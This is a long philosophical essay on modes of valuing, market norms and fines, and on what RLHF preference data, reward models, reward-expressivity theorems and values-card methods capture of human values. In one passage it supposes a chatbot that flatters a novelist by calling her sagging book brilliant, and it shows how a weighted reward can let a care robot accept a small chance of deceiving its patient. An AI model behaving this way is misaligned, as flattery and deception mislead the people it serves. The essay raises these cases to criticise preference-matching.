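The outrage is also easy to weaken. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept such trades when someone describes them as routine, or as tragic choices between two sacred values. In Johnny's case, Robert's decision could be described as a choice between lives, because a million dollars of hospital equipment might save several other children. His long hesitation might be a sign that he had thought of them.

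Tetlock notes that economists insist nobody can avoid taboo trades when resources are scarce. Suppose a council pays £2 million for a road crossing that will save one life on average, but turns down a £5 million crash barrier that would also save one. Those choices imply a price for a life of between £2 million and £5 million, even if every councillor says that life is priceless.

Refusing to look at the implied price can also lead to more deaths. If the same council spends £50 million removing asbestos to save one life, it could have saved 25 by spending the money on crossings, provided enough roads need them.

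Anderson can reply that the implied price describes the council's choices but not its reasons. The councillors may have approved the crossing because children use it to get to school, and comparing two projects doesn't require a common scale for everything people value. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks the councillors secretly believe in a price for lives, but it doesn't justify spending £50 million on asbestos. The 25 people who would otherwise die on the roads are worth caring about too, and caring about them properly requires finding out what a crossing costs.

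Anderson's theory lets the council compare how many lives each project would save per pound without asking what anyone would pay to avoid death. The council might still have a special duty to remove asbestos that it put into its own schools, although that duty would have to be very strong to outweigh 24 extra deaths. It is harder to decide how much to spend on safety altogether when the town also needs a library. An analyst can answer that question with her £9 million figure. Anderson would leave citizens to debate it, and their decision will imply a price even if they don't mention one.

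### When a fine becomes a price

Whether putting a price on something changes how people treat it is something researchers can test. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, did so at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children after closing time and a teacher had to wait with them. After four weeks, six of the centres, chosen at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels for arriving more than ten minutes late. That was less than an hour's pay for a babysitter. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17. Averaging the paper's figures gives the following numbers of late pick-ups per centre each week:

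| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never had a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

One explanation is that before the fine, the parents saw the teacher's time as a kindness and tried not to take advantage of it, but afterwards they saw it as a service they could buy as much of as they liked. If so, this is a good example of market norms replacing the norms for a gift.

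But the parents may just have inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen if they were late. Their contract didn't mention lateness, so before the fine they might have feared that a centre would expel a child whose parents were often late. This easily explains why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, whereas the first explanation needs an extra assumption, which Gneezy and Rustichini state as "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They conclude that their data can't rule out either explanation.

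Fines don't always have this effect. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, studied the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which started fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96. The town had involved parents in designing the scheme and justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine also rose with the parents' income and the length of the delay, and in extreme cases the town could exclude a child. Any of these differences, or the size of the fine, could explain the fall. In an online survey about an imagined day-care centre, people also said that a fine would make them come late less often, but they may not behave as they predict.

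The Haifa results therefore show that a fine can accompany an increase in the behaviour it was meant to discourage, but they are weak evidence that the fine crowds out kindness. They also don't establish how parents ought to regard the teachers. Perhaps the centres should have treated late care as an ordinary service and paid the teachers properly for it, since the fines went to the owners and the teachers who stayed late received nothing extra.

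### Whether people can change what a sale means

The fines in Haifa and Asnières may have meant different things to the parents who paid them. In "Markets Without Symbolic Limits" (2015), the philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argue that the meaning of a sale is a convention that people can change. Cash is the usual gift at some weddings, but guests at others would be embarrassed to give it. If a society thinks selling kidneys expresses contempt for the body, but a kidney market would save many lives, they think the society should change the meaning it gives to such sales. They compare this to the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, who honoured their dead by eating them. The practice spread a fatal brain disease called kuru, which gave the Fore a good reason to honour the dead in another way.

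Satz is also sceptical of arguments from meaning. In Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, she writes that a religious person can buy a bible without thinking that its price expresses its worth, and that a paid carer can still love the children she looks after. She makes an exception for a few goods, such as friendship, that a sale destroys.

Jacob Sparks replied to Brennan and Jaworski in "Can't Buy Me Love" (2017). He argues that one part of a sale's meaning isn't conventional, because people making an exchange always express a preference for what they get over what they give up. A man who accepts a million dollars to drop a friend shows that he prefers the money to the friendship, whatever his society thinks about cash. If friends shouldn't have that preference, changing the convention won't remove the objection to what he did.

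This is a good reply about friendship, but it doesn't extend to every controversial sale. Someone who sells a kidney prefers the money to a second kidney, and it isn't obvious that she shouldn't. Someone who donates a kidney also exchanges it for something she prefers, a stranger's recovery. Sparks needs an account of which preferences are inappropriate, and Anderson's expressive norms could provide one.

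Anderson can also say that her case against Grace's contract doesn't depend on what the contract symbolizes. Daniel and Marie would be treating a disabled baby like a faulty lamp even in a society where everyone thought such contracts showed great devotion. Brennan and Jaworski could agree that refusing the baby is wrong, but say it is wrong because of what happens to her. Their objection is stronger when a sale has no victim, as when someone objects to paid kidney donation only because it seems undignified.

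Satz points out that the law should not necessarily forbid a sale just because it expresses a poor way of valuing something. One of her examples is a best man who reads out a wedding toast he bought online. He may be letting his friend down, but that is for the two of them to settle.

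## What preference data and reward models record about valuing

Kahneman and colleagues asked people to express their concern for birds as a sum of money. Companies that build AI chatbots ask even less of their raters, who only have to say which of two answers is better. The companies collect many of these choices and train their systems to give the answers people would pick. From Anderson's point of view, the question is how much the data records of the way those people value things.

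### From choices to a score

A language model is a program that learns to predict how a piece of text continues. A good predictor isn't necessarily helpful, so developers usually train it further on people's judgments. A rater reads a question and two answers, A and B, and marks the one she prefers. Developers then train a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score, *r*. The standard formula linking scores to choices is:

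P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts that raters will choose A half the time. If A scores 1 higher, it predicts 73%, and if A scores 3 higher, 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding 100 to both does not change the predictions.

A small gap can arise because everyone slightly prefers A or because people with firm views disagree, so the gap does not reliably measure how strongly people hold their preferences.

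The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe a newer method, direct preference optimization, that learns from the same kind of choices without a separate reward model. They also found researchers replacing human raters with other language models.

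### Three raters and a bracelet

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to keep an ugly bracelet, like the one in Anderson's example. A friend gave it to her, she promised the friend she would keep it, and similar bracelets sell for more every year. The chatbot gives two answers, one advising her to keep it and the other to sell it. Three raters give identical labels by choosing "keep", but Farah does so because of the friendship, Greg because of the rising price, and Hilde because of the promise.

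Now suppose the woman adds that she and her friend have fallen out for good. Farah switches to "sell", because she thinks the bracelet has lost its point. Greg doesn't, since the price is still rising, and neither does Hilde, who thinks a promise outlasts a friendship. Two raters in three still say "keep", so the best-fitting gap is the one that makes the probability two thirds:

1/(1 + exp(−gap)) = 2/3, so gap = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

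That looks like a moderate preference for keeping the bracelet, and none of the raters has one. Farah thinks the woman should sell it, and the other two are as sure as before that she should keep it. Other changes to the story give the same number:

| What the woman adds | Farah | Greg | Hilde | Best-fitting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Keep | Keep | Keep | No finite gap |
| The friendship is over | Sell | Keep | Keep | 0.69 |
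| The price has started to fall | Keep | Sell | Keep | 0.69 |
| The friend has released her from the promise | Keep | Keep | Sell | 0.69 |

The first row has no finite answer because a bigger gap always makes three unanimous labels more probable. In practice, developers limit how far training can go. In each of the other rows, a different reason no longer applies, but a developer who looked only at the gap couldn't tell which.

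Later training can also turn a split among raters into near-certainty. Suppose the chatbot is equally likely to give either answer at first, and the usual penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour has weight β. Training then pushes the odds of "keep" towards exp(gap/β) to 1. With a gap of ln 2 and a weight of 1, the odds are 2 to 1, which matches the split among raters. With a weight of 0.1, they are 1,024 to 1, so the chatbot would almost never give the advice Farah prefers.

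### What better data would add

Defenders of reward models can reasonably reply that a reward model normally reads the whole conversation before it scores an answer, so the score can depend on whether the friends have quarrelled. With enough labels for each version of the story, the model could fit every row of the table. If developers also told it which rater gave which label, it could learn that only the friendship affects Farah's answer and only the price affects Greg's. Smart and colleagues quote an observation by Poddar and others, from a 2024 paper on personalizing this kind of training, that preferences depend on "unobserved, hidden user context".

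So a score can express a great deal, and most of the loss occurs earlier, when developers decide which choices to collect. If no rater reads about the quarrel, all three reasons predict the same labels. A reward model built from a language model may still correctly predict that a quarrel matters, but it would have learned this from the huge amount of writing about friendship in its training data, not from the raters.

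Some of the loss comes from using a single number. In the earlier choice between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist, suppose raters split evenly when the lawyer's salary is £60,000, and evenly again when it is £61,000, but 95% of them prefer the £61,000 post to the £60,000 one. Under the formula, the gaps between the scores would have to be 0, 0 and about 2.9, which is impossible with three scores. The best available scores would make the extra £1,000 look less attractive than it is, or make it count against the clarinet. Better data wouldn't help, because the data already contain this pattern.

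### What alignment researchers take values to be

Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values, to find out what the researchers thought values were. They report that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 87% used utility maximization, openly or implicitly. Only 9% based values on principles. One starting point for the review was "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment", a 2024 critique of this reliance on preferences. Smart and colleagues cite Anderson's book among works that take a more complex view.

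Their sample makes the figures less surprising. They chose four influential papers, including three with human preferences or human feedback in the title, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count and kept 94 that treated values as a central topic. Researchers who cite work on human feedback are likely to use preferences, so the 82% describes that line of research better than it describes the whole field. It also doesn't cover papers published after 2024.

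The annotators also disagreed about some of the philosophical questions, and gave the same answer on whether a paper was monist or pluralist only 54% of the time. Cohen's kappa for that question was 0.218, where 0 means people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 means they always agree. Agreement was about 85% on whether a paper relied on preferences and 84% on whether it maximized utility, so the results on those questions are more reliable. Smart and colleagues put their average agreement at about 85%, but the 15 figures in their table average about 70%.

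They also infer too much from the methods they found. They write that optimizing for preferences commits a researcher to believing, at a minimum, that values are individual, static and monist. But a nurse can use a score to decide which patients to see first without thinking it measures everything that matters about those patients. In one of the four starting papers, Ouyang and others warn that their method aligns a model with their labellers and researchers, not with "any broader notion of 'human values'". The review gives good evidence that many researchers never say what values are, but much weaker evidence that they are monists.

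### Which goals a reward can express

Training a chatbot on scores is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single numerical reward. Several researchers have since tried to establish when this is true.

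In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest step. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies (rules for what to do in each situation), a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of the courses that events might take. They proved that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks of each kind. For instance, no Markov reward can express the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

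A simpler task with the same difficulty involves a care robot that passes through two bedrooms and should leave a lamp on in exactly one of them. Its reward in each room depends only on whether it leaves that room's lamp on or off:

- The acceptable totals are on₁ + off₂ and off₁ + on₂.
- The unacceptable totals are on₁ + on₂ and off₁ + off₂.

Each pair of totals contains the same four numbers, so both pairs have the same sum. The acceptable totals therefore can't both be higher than the unacceptable ones. The problem disappears if the reward in the second room can depend on a record of what the robot did in the first. The result therefore matters less for chatbots, because their reward models usually take the whole conversation as input.

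Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give exact conditions. On their reading of the hypothesis, a Markov reward can represent someone's preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The first two, completeness and transitivity, are what any utility function already needs: she can rank any two prospects, and her rankings form a single order. The other three are:

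- **Independence:** she prefers A to B exactly when she prefers a gamble with A as one of the prizes to the same gamble with B in its place.
- **Continuity:** if she ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same experience before two possible futures may shrink the difference between them, by a factor that depends only on that experience, but can't reverse it.

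John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences meet the first four conditions exactly when expected utility can represent them. Bowling and colleagues point out that someone whose preferences meet only those four still has a reward function, but the reward for each step may depend on everything that came before it.

Completeness rules out incomparable careers. Independence is also hard to reconcile with the preferences of the mother of Leila and Sam. When both children have the same chance of recovery, she may be indifferent between treating Leila and treating Sam. By independence, she should then be indifferent between tossing a coin and treating Sam, since the toss only replaces a 50% chance of treating Sam with a 50% chance of treating Leila. But she thinks the coin toss is better, because it gives each child a chance. Counting "Sam is treated after a fair toss" and "Sam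 is treated without one" as different outcomes avoids the conflict, but whoever lists the outcomes must already know that fairness matters.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from the same theorem that rewards can encode only goals that involve neither incomparability nor incommensurability. This is right about incomparability, at least for a single reward, but wrong about incommensurability if "incommensurable" means that goods call for different modes of valuing. A woman who loves a dog and uses a saw can still rank saving the dog above saving the saw, and a reward can represent that ranking.

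### Goods that shouldn't be traded

Anderson ranks some modes of valuing above others, which suggests giving goals an order of priority. For example, a care robot should save as much time as it can without ever deceiving its patient.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that one reward can replace several like these only if the combined goal ranks policies by a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Strict priority isn't a weighted sum, except in trivial cases. Suppose each deception counts as −1,000 and each minute saved as +1. A policy with a 1-in-10,000 chance of deceiving the patient loses only 0.1 on average, so it outranks a completely honest policy if it saves one more minute. A larger penalty reduces the risk of deception the robot will accept to save a minute, but never brings it to zero.

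Skalse and Abate prove similar results for other goals, such as doing as well as possible on whichever objective is going worst. They also consider instructions about what an agent *could* do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". A reward can express this in one environment, but generally no single reward expresses it in every environment.

These results concern the ranking of every policy from best to worst. A reward can always make one chosen policy the best if that policy is fixed and involves no randomness, so a completely honest robot could still come first. Skalse and Abate use the stricter standard of a full ranking because training seldom finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters.

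In an earlier dispute, David Silver and colleagues claimed that a single reward can represent both weighted combinations of objectives and an aversion to risk. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argued against relying on a single reward. Skalse and Abate's results support Silver and colleagues on weighted combinations but not on risk, at least for Markov rewards. Whether a cautious person accepts a gamble may depend on how much she has already won, and a Markov reward can't take that into account.

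Engineers who want some goals to take strict priority over others can use more than one reward. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) drop the continuity condition and give the agent a list of rewards in order of importance, so that a later reward matters only when the earlier ones are tied. They show that the best policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward. Anderson's ranking of modes is therefore an obstacle to using a single reward, but engineers can still program an agent with several ranked ones.

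In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that rewards get their meaning only from the preferences between policies that they represent, so two sets of rewards that produce the same preferences mean the same thing. If they are right, a reward can reflect the difference between loving a friend and finding him useful only where that difference affects which policy someone prefers.

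### Whether plural values defeat every utility function

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no utility function can completely represent human values. He starts from Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. He concludes that if Berlin is right, human values lack the single order that a utility function requires.

This doesn't follow, because goods can be ranked even if they share no unit. Spizzirri needs the stronger claim that some values are incomparable. The two careers make that claim plausible, but a set of utility functions can represent an incomplete ranking even though a single function can't.

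Spizzirri argues that proposals of this kind only postpone the problem, because the system has to pick one option when it acts. It must rely on hidden weights, choose arbitrarily, or ask a human every time, and he thinks a system that chooses arbitrarily can't be called aligned with human values.

But people are in the same position. Someone who becomes a clarinettist without ranking the careers hasn't betrayed her values. Spizzirri's own example is content moderation, where free expression can conflict with users' safety. If a thoughtful moderator could defend either removing a post or leaving it up, a system that does either acts within her values. It would act against them if it removed the post because the writer was unpopular. The moderator may also want the system to treat similar posts alike, but it can do that without having found the one correct weighting of free expression against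 safety.

Spizzirri's better argument is that a person who picks A over B may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim, a wish to conform or a misunderstanding, and the record is the same in every case. He adds that no further behavioural data could resolve the ambiguity. This claim is too strong, since asking Farah again next month would help to show whether her choice was a whim, and telling her about the quarrel reveals her reason. But more data can't settle whether she *ought* to care about the friendship more than the price. Anderson would agree, because she thinks settling that question takes an exchange of reasons. Spizzirri also limits his conclusion to specifications that nobody keeps revising, so it doesn't rule out systems whose developers keep listening to objections.

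### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models themselves to choose between pairs of outcomes, then fitted a utility function to the choices. Smart and colleagues report the study's conclusion that recent models have broad and coherent value systems, which fit the axioms of utility theory better as the models become more capable.

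Part of this coherence comes from the method. A model that has to pick one of two outcomes can't call them incomparable, so its choices will look complete whatever produces them. A lack of cycles is better evidence of coherence. There are eight ways to answer the three questions that compare A with B, B with C, and A with C, and two of them form a cycle, so a model that answered at random would produce cycles in about a quarter of triples. If a model produces far fewer, its choices have some order.

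Smart and colleagues doubt that this is surprising, because developers train models according to the same theory of rational choice. That training may explain where the order comes from, but the order could still be real.

A more basic doubt is whether the choices are stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that evaluations of language models' cultural alignment are unreliable. A utility function fitted to forced choices would be unreliable too if the model's answers changed with the order or wording of the options, or when it was allowed to answer "neither".

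Even stable utilities wouldn't show that a model values anything in Anderson's sense, which involves perception, emotion and conduct as well as choice. Gabriel and Ghazavi's *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) discusses whether AI could be compassionate or caring, and treats care as a standing disposition that depends on what an agent would do across many different circumstances, not on a few choices among fixed options. A model might choose "a stranger recovers from an illness" over "I receive £1,000" every time and still ignore a user who mentions that she feels ill.

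### What a forced choice can reveal

A forced choice also leaves out responses that are important to Anderson. A friend who hears the billionaire's offer should refuse it indignantly. If a survey makes her choose between the friendship and a series of rising sums, with no way to object, an analyst can infer a price for the friendship, or at least a minimum price, from her answers. A label also wouldn't show whether Robert hesitated before saving Johnny, which mattered a great deal to participants in Tetlock and colleagues' hospital experiment.

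A developer can learn much more from a series of choices than from a single one. Suppose the woman could exchange her bracelet for an identical one that would sell for slightly more. Greg would tell her to make the exchange. Farah and Hilde would tell her not to, Farah because the friend didn't give her the other bracelet, and Hilde because the woman promised to keep this one. If the friendship then ended, Farah and Hilde would give different answers. With these two changes to the story, a developer can tell all three raters apart and see that Greg treats the bracelet as an investment while Farah cherishes it for the friend's sake.

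In principle, someone could make all of Farah's choices without sharing her attitude. A dealer might, if he thought buyers paid extra for presents from people who were still friends with the owner, but that case is too far-fetched to worry a developer. More importantly, Farah's attitude includes things that aren't choices, such as thinking of her friend when she sees the bracelet and being upset if she loses it. A chatbot may not need any of this to give her good advice, but it does need to predict what she would say when the circumstances change.

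Developers can also learn raters' reasons without changing the story, because raters compare whole answers and not just verdicts. Suppose both answers advise the woman to keep the bracelet, but one mentions her friend and the other mentions the price. Farah will probably choose the first and Greg the second, so their labels will differ even before the quarrel. This only works if someone writes answers that give those reasons, and a rater may still choose the first answer just because it is better written.

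## Training AI on descriptions of values instead of choices

A developer who wants to know why Farah would keep the bracelet could ask her. Farah would mention her friend, Hilde would mention the promise, and Greg, if he answered honestly, would mention the price. Several researchers have proposed training AI systems on answers like these. On Anderson's account, a full answer would describe the mode of valuing, the object that merits it, the norms for expressing it and the reasons that justify it. We can therefore check how much of this each proposal records.

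### Preferences built from evaluative concepts

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A system that learns only the preferences won't be able to extend them to new cases. "Preference" is a thin concept because it conveys only that one option ranks above another. Concepts such as beauty, humour and health are thick because they both describe and evaluate a thing. Someone who calls a joke cruel, for example, is saying that it hurts people and that this is bad.

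One could keep the utility function and treat it as a summary of such evaluations. A program would score an answer for honesty, helpfulness and so on, then combine the scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much to recommend this but raise two objections. First, combining the scores assumes that people can always trade one value against another, and the total doesn't record why they accepted the trade. Second, many evaluative concepts are too complicated to treat as simple features. To judge whether an action was helpful, for instance, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do.

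They propose modelling a decision in three stages, which they call evaluate, commensurate and decide. One of their examples is a person who can stay in a democratic country where she may fall into poverty, or move to a country that offers security but no political freedom. Suppose there is also a third country, as free as her own and slightly more secure. In the first stage, she ranks the countries separately for freedom and for security. In the second, she combines the rankings as far as she can. The third country is clearly better than her own, but she may be unable to rank it against the secure, unfree one. In the third stage she chooses, and the model implies only that she won't stay in her own country.

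Training AI on descriptions of values is close to the approach of Anderson, whom Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, because it doesn't assume a common scale. But it captures standards better than ways of valuing. "Honest" and "beautiful" describe what is good about an answer or a painting, but not whether anyone should respect, love or use anything. A list of standards therefore leaves out these attitudes, which Anderson considers more basic. Some thick concepts, such as "considerate", "callous" and "condescending", do describe how people treat one another. A program that could apply "condescending" correctly would have to encode a good deal about the norms for expressing respect.

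### Norms for an assistant

Knowing what a user values doesn't settle how a chatbot should treat her. Suppose she has written a novel that drags in the second half, and she asks for an opinion, hoping for praise. A system that matched her preferences might call the book brilliant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align a general-purpose chatbot with "the normative ideal of an assistant", and more specialized systems with standards for their tasks. A good assistant would presumably tell her about the slow second half, tactfully.

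Anderson would probably agree with this ideal, since she wants doctors to follow standards of the same kind. An assistant plausibly owes its user respect and consideration, but not a parent's love. The ideal also helps when preferences conflict. If a man asks on Monday for help to stop gambling and on Friday for betting tips, an assistant that tries to match his preferences has no clear instruction to follow. An assistant could first remind him of what he said on Monday.

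Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, a process that resembles Anderson's exchange of reasons. The negotiation would be hard because a company that sells subscriptions has an interest in defining a good assistant as one that people keep paying for. The company also knows far more about the system than its users do.

### Values as policies of attention

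In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Joe Edelman (2021), a researcher now at the Meaning Alignment Institute, argues that people often make an important choice before the one that anybody records. For example, a man who makes a witty remark to his colleagues had already decided to look for witty things to say, and this determined which remarks he considered. Edelman calls such a decision about what to look for an attentional policy. He thinks a person's values are the policies she adopts because she judges them to be part of living well. Elsewhere, he has equated values in this sense with Anderson's ideals, though he uses the idea more practically and doesn't restrict it to morality.

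Other policies are only means to an end. A driver watches the road so that she doesn't crash, whereas someone may be honest with his friends because he thinks honesty is part of friendship. Edelman suggests three ways for an interviewer to tell these apart:

- Ask for the person's reasons. The driver has one goal, while the honest friend has many loosely connected reasons and may feel he is still discovering them.
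- Ask whether she would be glad to have a clone or a machine do it for her. The driver would, but the friend wouldn't send a clone to confide in people.
- Ask where her attention goes. The driver keeps checking that she is safe, while the friend isn't monitoring the results of his honesty.

The questions give the right result for the bracelet. Its owner wouldn't want a clone to cherish it for her, even though she values it only because of her friend. The questions also fit Anderson's account of ideals, since nobody can become a certain kind of person by having a machine do it for them.

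Edelman's questions work badly for love. The mother at the swimming pool watches her son so that he doesn't drown. She has one goal, would gladly have a lifeguard watch too, and checks on him constantly. By Edelman's questions, her watching resembles the driver's, but on Anderson's account it is part of how she loves her son.

The same problem affects his example of Janet, who takes a miserable job because she can't feed her children otherwise. Edelman thinks her choice expresses her values if she was looking for ways to take responsibility for her family. If she was desperately looking for any job that would feed them, he thinks the choice reflects her situation more than her values. He is right that Janet would prefer a better situation, and that an employer shouldn't cite her choice as evidence that she likes the job. But a mother who takes any job that will feed her children is acting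 for their sake. Anderson would call that an expression of love, and it is one even if Janet has no other options.

### From an interview to a card

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) developed this idea into a method for collecting values. They define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely instrumental. For example, someone who wants to reconnect with an old friend over dinner needs a restaurant that is open, which is a merely instrumental criterion, but may also want one where they can talk intimately, which reflects a value.

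A values card has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The card "Honest Exchange", for example, lists precise phrasings, details that do justice to the topic, and openings for the other person to share what they know. The card "Embodied Authenticity" lists bodily sensations that show whether a person means what they are saying. People described by either card might say that they value honesty.

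In the trial, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 interviewed participants about how ChatGPT should respond in one of three cases: a Christian girl is considering an abortion, a parent has a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or a user wants to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 carried. When people replied with slogans or rules, GPT-4 could ask about a time they had acted on the value, a person they admired, or the good that the rule protects. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

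Klingefjord and colleagues print one interview in full. The participant wrote that the girl shouldn't have an abortion, because life is sacred, the baby feels pain and has a soul, and the girl would be committing murder. After several questions about the participant's own life, GPT-4 offered her a card called "Religious Adherence". It lists feelings of loyalty and blessing, situations where her religious beliefs guide her decisions, actions that align with those beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them.

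The card includes the participant's ideal of living by her faith, but omits the baby she thought merited protection and her main reason for protecting it. People who disagree with her about abortion should still want an accurate record of what she thinks. She also objected that the card would have ChatGPT encourage people in other religions, which she believed to be false. GPT-4 told her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT. She accepted the card for use with fellow Christians, but the card doesn't mention that limit.

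Some of this loss is deliberate. Klingefjord and colleagues try to get past ideology, which they define as statements meant to justify one social order or political arrangement over another. This probably makes agreement easier. But by their definition, much of Anderson's case for limiting markets is ideological, and so is Hannah's view that her town should look after its old woods. Anderson particularly wants citizens to exchange reasons like these.

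### Which value is wiser

The next step is to link the cards. In this method, one value is wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, because the first clarifies what mattered about the second or balances it with other concerns. GPT-4 writes a story about someone who moves from one value to another, and participants say whether that person became wiser. In one story, someone who relied on discipline realizes that curiosity leads to achievement more reliably. If most participants agree that the person became wiser, an arrow runs from the old value's card to the new one's. Klingefjord and colleagues call the result a moral graph.

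They rank the cards with PageRank, an algorithm devised to rank web pages. Suppose one participant thinks value A is wiser than value B, and another thinks value D is wiser than A. A and D have one vote each, but PageRank puts D first because D's vote comes from A, which also has a vote. With a common setting, the scores are 0.47 for D, 0.34 for A and 0.18 for B.

The trial recruited 500 people to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI funded it, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*. The participants produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, and half of them finished within 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89% said their own value had ended up in a fair position, and 75% said they had gained respect for other participants. The method also scored better on questions about fairness and trust than two comparison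 studies on Pol.is, a website where people submit statements and vote on them.

These results are encouraging for such divisive questions, though Klingefjord and colleagues conclude more from some of them than the evidence supports. In an appendix, they cite the 89% figure as evidence that people endorsed the winning value over their own. But someone can think her value was placed fairly without thinking another value is better.

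Klingefjord and colleagues also checked whether cards apply beyond the question they came from. Participants selected 38.2% of the cards they saw from their own question and 38.3% of those from the other two. The researchers take this as evidence that the cards generalize. It could also mean that the cards are too vague to fit one question better than another, which would be awkward for the researchers because they criticize other methods for vagueness.

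In 60 of the conversations about abortion, the participant had had or considered one. The most common value in these conversations was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of them, or about 13. As more people took part, it rose towards the top of the PageRank order, but it slipped slightly when the researchers counted votes instead. If the same happened with other values held by people with relevant experience, and on other subjects, PageRank would have an advantage over voting, but one value from 13 conversations can't establish that.

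The arrows are the part of the method that comes closest to what Anderson means by justification, because each rests on a story like the ones she expects people to tell in defence of their ideals. But GPT-4 wrote the stories, and it was instructed to make the change in values look like a gain in wisdom. A good writer could make the opposite change look wise too, perhaps by describing a father who realizes that his son's curiosity about the piano won't last unless the boy practises. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the results. Showing some participants the reverse story would be a good way to find out how much they do.

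### Respect and use on two cards

Suppose Dev directs plays at a small theatre, Lena is his stage manager, and he needs someone to work on Sunday. Here are two invented cards for how he might approach her:

| Respect for Lena | Use of Lena |
|---|---|
| REASONS for the change that she could accept | HOURS when she is free |
| FACTS she would need in order to decide | TASKS she does faster than anyone else |
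| CHANCES for her to refuse without being punished | SIGNS of tiredness that lead to mistakes |
| PROMISES he has already made to her | COST of finding someone else |

If Dev follows only the second list, he may tell Lena that the play will close without her, even if it won't. If he follows the first, he will tell her the truth and accept a refusal. The cards therefore capture much of what Anderson says about how valuing someone shapes perception and deliberation.

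The cards lose other parts of Anderson's account. A swindler also attends to the facts Lena would need to decide, so that he can hide them from her, so the card's summary has to specify what to do with the things one notices. Nothing on the first card implies that Dev should mind if the producer cheats Lena out of her overtime. Adding "TIMES when others treat her unfairly" would get him to notice the cheating, but he could notice it without caring.

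The second card might never be written, because Klingefjord and colleagues would filter out Dev's criteria as instrumental. He only wants someone to cover Sunday and would gladly let a computer draw up the rota. Filtering out such criteria makes sense if the aim is to find out what people live by. But Anderson counts use as a mode of valuing, and a system needs to recognize it to detect when someone is merely using another person.

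The arrows don't fit Anderson's ranking of modes very well either. An arrow from use to respect would mean that once Dev respects Lena, he no longer needs to think of her as useful. But he still has to know when she is available, and on Anderson's view he may use her work in any way that respect permits. The method allows for values that balance two others, so a third card could combine respect and use by listing the hours Lena has agreed to work. The graph would then contain the right answer, but only because somebody had already worked out how respect limits use.

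### Thick models and written constitutions

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) turn these ideas into a research programme. They worry that information about people's values gets distorted as it passes through institutions. A user wants meaningful connection, which the app records as engagement, the company reports as daily active users, and investors see as quarterly revenue. They propose "thick models of value", such as values cards, which represent values with enough structure to distinguish them from fads and addictions and to keep track of people's reasons for their values.

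The proposal covers two parts of Anderson's account that a bare ranking leaves out: norms of expression and justification. Where people bow in greeting, bowing is how they show respect, and Edelman and colleagues point out that preferences can't represent this. An economist can add a reward for bowing, but the model then treats the bow as something the person happens to enjoy. For justification, a thick model could record that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible, and count a change in her values as progress if it corrects an error or omission.

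Edelman and colleagues judge what is worth wanting more than they suggest. They say that they aren't imposing any particular vision of a good life, and compare their approach to a grammar, which constrains how people speak without telling them what to say. But one of the approaches they describe would exclude "acquiring wealth" from a person's values because it is merely instrumental. Someone who wants to be rich for its own sake may be making a mistake, but saying so requires a view about what is worth wanting. Anderson takes such views openly and gives reasons for them.

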